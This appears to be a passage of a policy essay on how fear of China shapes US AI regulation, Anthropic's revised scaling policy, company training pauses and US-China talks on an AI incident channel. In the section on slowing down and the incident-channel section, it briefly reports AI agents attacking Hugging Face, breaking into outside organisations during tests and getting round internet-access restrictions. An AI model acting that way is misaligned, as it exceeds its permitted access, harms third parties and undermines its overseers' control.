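| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | The House passed it, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
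| July 2025 | Lighter federal rules | The AI Action Plan adopted this aim |
| December 2025 | Federal action against state AI laws | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court |
| May 2026 | No federal review of new models before release | Trump put off the order, then signed a weaker one |

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The table suggests that invoking China works much better with the president than with legislators. Even Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may not have been due to fear of China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", but Newsom's main objection was that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of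 security. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and New York has passed a similar one.

Companies have since spent heavily on legislative elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in August 2025 that raised over $100 million. Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has started two funds for state politics.

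### The order Trump put off

The best-documented case is the executive order in the last row of the table. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because the model could find and exploit security flaws. This ability alarmed officials in Washington, who spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

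Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives in attendance, but he postponed the ceremony hours before it was to begin. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

Trump's staff and allies gave other reasons. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying the main one was that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to him in the previous day or so. Politico, which Kahn cites, reported that Sacks feared that the scheme would work like a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later president might make it compulsory.

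Fear of losing the lead is a poor reason for opposing this order. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and no company would have had to take part. Even if every developer had waited the full 90 days, its researchers could have kept using the new model and training the next one, so the delay would mainly have cost the companies sales. Sacks's worry about where a voluntary scheme might lead is more reasonable, but it doesn't depend on competition with China.

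Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, this time without a ceremony, PBS reported. The review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to a law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The lobbying delayed the order by 12 days and coincided with the 60-day cut to the review period. China was the public justification, but on this evidence dislike of regulation had more influence.

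National security was also a reason to restrict American AI that spring. Kahn reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, one of the country's most capable models. The same administration thought a voluntary review might slow America down.

### Whether dropping the rules would help

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that, because of competition with China, every extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. He considers all three of the argument's assumptions false: that technological leads last, that rules slow developers down, and that a country is safer without the rules.

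He notes against the first that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but a gap in scores is a poor guide to how far behind China is in time. Chinese developers soon reach any given American level, but the Americans have usually moved on by then, so a country can keep its lead. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself may care only about who is ahead when that happens.

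Abiri argues against the second claim, saying that good rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He acknowledges that much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and it's unclear how far that research applies to AI. Some safety rules would delay developers very little, but others, such as a compulsory three-month wait, would delay them by months.

His objection to the third assumption is the most persuasive. Weak rules could make it easier for criminals to attack computer networks now, for small groups to make biological weapons later, and for developers to deploy general AI they can't control. All of this could happen with American systems even if the United States were well ahead of China.

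### Public money and permits

Appeals for public money based on fear of China go back at least to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker investigation cited by Transformer. One official looked into the claim and concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI instead got billions of dollars from Microsoft.

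In 2024 the congressional commission on China recommended that the United States pursue general AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Two years later, no public programme of this kind exists. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is meant to use AI and government data for scientific research, and building general AI is still left to private companies.

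Military suppliers have done better. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That can't be true of total spending, though he may have meant something narrower. Wang also took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War" the day after Trump's inauguration. Palantir's chief executive makes similar arguments.

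These sums matter to the companies that receive them but are small compared with private investment. The 2024 request was less than 0.3% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. For the largest developers, permits probably matter more than grants, because developers often wait years for an electricity connection and many communities oppose new data centres. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, argues that the supposed arms race brings American companies patronage from their own government and perhaps from other governments.

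Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and the fund reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion by betting largely on energy, chips and data centres. Someone who truly expected a race to general AI would invest in the same things, so making money from that belief doesn't show that it is false or insincere.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing while others carried on. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company will do by itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went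 ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

In a document that governs its decisions, Anthropic, a leading developer, claims that it is pointless for one developer to pause alone. Anthropic doesn't mention China there, and refers to "competitors" and "other frontier AI developers" without giving their nationalities. It does mention foreign governments as possible attackers who might steal or misuse a model.

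The new conditions for a delay also suggest that American competitors matter most for now. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if necessary in either of two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The commitment ends once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
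2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that its model is safe. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

OpenAI and Google are usually closer behind Anthropic than any Chinese company is, so they would normally rule out the first situation by themselves. China would matter more in the second. Even if all the American developers took strong precautions, a single Chinese developer that was about to catch up without such precautions would be enough to release Anthropic from its commitment. An American developer in the same position would also be enough.

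Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It was often impossible to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and some planned safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, would be very hard for one company to achieve. Fear of China probably contributed indirectly through the political climate, since the company says policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The other two reasons would apply without that fear.

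GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, adds another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive response. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop commitments its competitors didn't share. He accepts that Anthropic had let people think its commitments were more binding than that. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists an appendix on competitors.

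### Slowing down anyway

Six months after that rewrite, American companies paused some of their work without waiting for others to do the same. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its newest models' training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI also suspended other work that let its most capable models use tools.

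Companies can therefore pause some work despite the fear of falling behind. But these pauses were short and partial, and the companies had strong reasons of their own, since few customers want an AI system that might attack a stranger's network. A two-week pause is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. Nobody yet knows whether a company would stop for half a year to deal with a danger that hadn't already embarrassed it.

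In a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading developers asked the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. They did not specify how this would work. Their appeal to government suggests that they saw limits to what one company could do.

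Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei remained as worried about China as before. Mint reports that he warned a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and thought Washington should keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China down. In effect, he wanted the controls to give American companies enough time to be careful.

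Trump's reply did not make this distinction. He posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and "the only one that is happy about it is China". Zuckerberg, who had written in August of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. His position is consistent if each company can judge its own risks, but it doesn't address the problem of the safest company losing business to the others.

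### Racing the company next door

American companies would have plenty of reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. In a May 2015 email, which became public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that AI was almost certainly coming and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. China published its national AI plan two years later. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for the company's search business.

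Sihao Huang, who studies Chinese AI, gave the same explanation in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He would bet that an average engineer at Google DeepMind doesn't wake up thinking about how to beat Baidu or Alibaba, and worries more about Anthropic and OpenAI. He is guessing at other people's motives, but his guess fits the record. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, added that Chinese engineers do see themselves as trying to catch up.

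A Chinese company can also be a commercial competitor. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. This is one of the few cases in which a Chinese advance visibly sped up an American developer. Altman might have reacted in much the same way to a strong model from Google.

Commercial competition explains why American AI companies race, but not why the government lets them. If every company would prefer to slow down but none dares to do so alone, the usual remedy is a rule that binds them all. The most common objection, which comes from fear of China, is that such a rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The largest effect of that fear may therefore be to keep the government from solving a problem that American companies create for one another.

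Congress might well have failed to regulate AI even without the fear of China. It has tried for more than 20 years to pass a general data privacy law and has failed, largely because of disputes over whether the law should override state laws and let individuals sue.

### If the threat is real

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University called the race a "dangerous fiction" in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), the paper on which Transformer's article is based, he and his co-authors trace how technology companies have used the story of a race to win contracts and avoid regulation. They are careful about attributing motives, and the article acknowledges that some people who tell the story have legitimate concerns.

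Supporters of the race reply that a threat can be real even if people profit from it, as the threat of the Soviet hydrogen bomb was. China's minister of state security has called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, Zhipu is openly trying to build systems that improve themselves, and Beijing could decide to race long before outsiders noticed. These supporters argue that a country should prepare for what a rival could do, because the rival's intentions may change.

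Lobbyists' use of the threat from China is not a good reason to dismiss it. "Fiction" is too strong a word for a rivalry that both governments describe in similar terms, although it fits the more specific claim that Beijing is already running a crash programme for general AI. If China is dangerous, Washington has good reason to protect American models from theft and restrict chip exports, but much less reason to loosen copyright rules or oppose a voluntary safety review.

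Fear of China can also discourage American politicians from talking to Chinese experts, a drawback that people who promote the fear seldom consider. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at an event with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. If contact with Chinese experts looks disloyal, American politicians will find it harder to learn whether China is racing.

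### How it looks from Beijing

Selina Xu, who leads research on China in Eric Schmidt's office, says in Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura* (2026) that she has heard Chinese policymakers justify refusing to slow down on the grounds that American chip controls are already slowing them. This is a second-hand report of private remarks, but it fits what Beijing has said in public.

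Under Amodei's proposal, American companies would slow down by choice and could speed up again, while Chinese companies would stay slow because they couldn't buy enough chips. The export controls make a slowdown look less risky to Americans, but they also lead the Chinese to suspect a trick. According to Prensa Libre, Beijing treats Amodei's support for the controls as evidence that calls for safety can be a cover for containment.

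American rhetoric has also weakened people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it is direct evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that talk of a race helps to produce one.

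Other causes have little to do with American rhetoric. Some Chinese engineers told the Wall Street Journal that the danger seems remote because their own systems are months behind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of assessing effects on society. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in late September that existential risk was not a major subject in Chinese policymaking, but *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival in mid-November.

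American developers' systems seem to influence Beijing more than their statements do. Anthropic restricted Mythos out of caution, but Beijing learned from the company's announcement what such a system could do. Beijing pressed Chinese companies to match Mythos, and in August Zhipu claimed to have done so. It is still unknown whether Chinese developers would also follow an American slowdown, because the pauses of 2026 lasted only a few weeks and the American companies stayed ahead throughout.

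## What talks between Washington and Beijing have achieved

Washington can speed up its own AI industry and restrict China's access to chips by itself, but an agreement needs Beijing too. In the assurance game, each side holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will. The talks since 2023 give some idea of how confident the two governments are. They have agreed on wording fairly easily, but they have set up almost nothing that would let either check what the other is doing.

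### Geneva and Lima

According to Fudan University, the talks grew out of the San Francisco summit of November 2023, where Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva for a day in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

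In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement didn't cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and neither side offered a way to check compliance. Still, Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks only four months earlier, over American arms sales to Taiwan, so any agreement on nuclear weapons was some progress.

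### Three summits in 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful AI models away from criminals and other non-state actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Three days later, the White House listed the summit's results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that covers 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef facilities, but not AI. China's foreign ministry then confirmed, without mentioning a protocol, that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

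Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society gives a more specific reason in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. She writes that Chinese officials at first treated Anthropic's Mythos as American hype, but then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and cyberattacks.

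The next talks took place in September, as part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. This arrangement gave AI a regular place on the agenda, but it also made AI one item in a larger bargain over tariffs, so a trade dispute could delay work on safety. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

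After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments published largely matching accounts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, which announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another exchange by November and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the same three things, but uses the term AI where the White House uses "super intelligence". The Chinese account adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

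According to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, the two presidents said their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". That statement is hard to reconcile with American chip controls, and the Foreign Ministry left it out of its own list.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. In the Chinese version, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.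 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

Without a text, it's hard to know what Washington and Beijing agreed. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the last would let thousands of drones choose their own targets once an officer had ordered the attack.

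The weaker versions would fit both armies' plans better. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. China's army wants AI to speed up its commanders' decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in the decision without really making it.

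### What an incident channel needs

The channel announced in September is the most concrete result so far, though it existed only in principle at the time of the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the channel's scope and operation were still unclear. Specialists told VOA, an American government broadcaster, what it would take to make the channel work.

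Each government would first have to learn about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. Existing rules only partly meet that need. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the reports go to the state rather than the federal government, and the Trump administration is trying to overturn state AI laws. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule would probably cover an AI agent that attacked a power company, but perhaps not one that escaped its controls inside a laboratory and did no damage.

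A company also can't report what it doesn't know. OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

The two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other about an incident. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it also requires each government to disclose more of its failures to a rival.

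Triolo expects dedicated technical staff to receive the notices, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would need to be on duty at all hours and able to reach senior officials. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Washington and Moscow set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. In the late 1980s, they opened permanently staffed centres for exchanging messages.

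Protecting secrets may be the hardest part. A useful warning explains what the system did and how to stop it, which could reveal an unpatched security hole or an ability the developer had kept secret. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information. One solution would be a short standard notice that gave the time, the networks affected and whether the attack was continuing, but left out how the model worked.

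Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident, so the other side would still have to investigate for itself. The channel would be most useful when both governments wanted to avoid a fight and needed to know quickly that neither had started one.

### Accidents, uses and pace

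A deal on AI could try to prevent accidents, restrict particular uses or limit the pace of development. The incident channel deals with accidents. The nuclear statement, the understanding Bessent described and the proposed protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals are all about uses.

Nothing the two governments have announced limits the pace of AI development. Each may train models of any size, buy or build as many chips as it can, and use AI systems to design better ones. Trump's "joint guardrails" could in theory include such a limit, but he has shown no sign of wanting one. According to Frudd, Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and treated the military understanding as separate from the competition.

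A state can keep every promise made so far and still race to general AI. The promises might prevent a war started by a malfunction, which would be very valuable. But they do little to weaken either side's reasons to hurry, because keeping them does not reduce its chance of coming first.

### How to check a limit on pace

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train one model. An H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a cluster of 100,000 would reach the limit in 29 days, and one of 10,000 in about 290 days. Inspectors would have to be able to find hidden clusters of around 10,000 chips in a country that probably has at least a million.

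They would begin without a reliable count, since Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents.

New chips would be easier to count than existing ones, because only a few factories make the best ones. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at a chip factory's gates could likewise count its output without seeing any designs. But most of those factories are in Taiwan, so even deciding who would sign an agreement on their behalf would be awkward.

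Counting chips also doesn't show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep training records, which inspectors could use to check that the snapshots came from the training it had declared. The plan also relies on tracking chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that inspectors didn't know about. Adding such a system to the millions of chips already in use would take time.

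A fixed limit on computing would also become weaker as methods improved. If methods triple in efficiency each year, as analysts often assume, the same computing does nine times as much after two years. The limit would then have to fall to a ninth of its original level to hold capability steady. Governments would have to agree on each reduction or on a formula for calculating it.

Both countries would have reasons to refuse inspection. American officials would worry that inspectors could learn how the best models work or help someone steal them. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American technological lead with China, according to VOA. Chinese officials might not want to show how many chips they had smuggled in, how few good ones they had, or what their army was doing with them.

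The two sides would also disagree about what limit was fair, even if each trusted the inspectors completely. Washington would prefer to freeze both countries' computing at its present level, which would preserve most of the American advantage. Beijing would prefer a common ceiling, because China could catch up while American developers waited at it.

### How much more to expect

Sisson did not expect major breakthroughs in November, but she told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Edemilson Paraná makes a stronger case for talks in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine. He argues that the two countries are in something like a security dilemma, and that exchanges about incidents and human control could keep their rivalry from escalating. A state magazine is likely to publish that message, but Sisson's view doesn't depend on trusting Beijing's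 motives.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more sceptical. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Semafor reports that some other critics think talks could backfire.

McGuire's view fits the record on the pace of AI development, which neither government has offered to limit in two and a half years of on-and-off talks. Sisson's view has more support on accidents. In May the two governments' accounts of what they had agreed about AI didn't match, but in September both announced the same channel and dialogue. That is progress, though neither government has yet had to keep a promise it wanted to break.

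An AI channel between Washington and Beijing might go unused in a crisis, when it would be most valuable. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel might be easier to keep open if technical staff ran it and used it for minor incidents too, so that answering a message didn't look like a political concession.

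Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January, which could leave little time for AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test was whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. The two governments could begin with the incident channel by naming the offices that will answer messages and sending a test notice.
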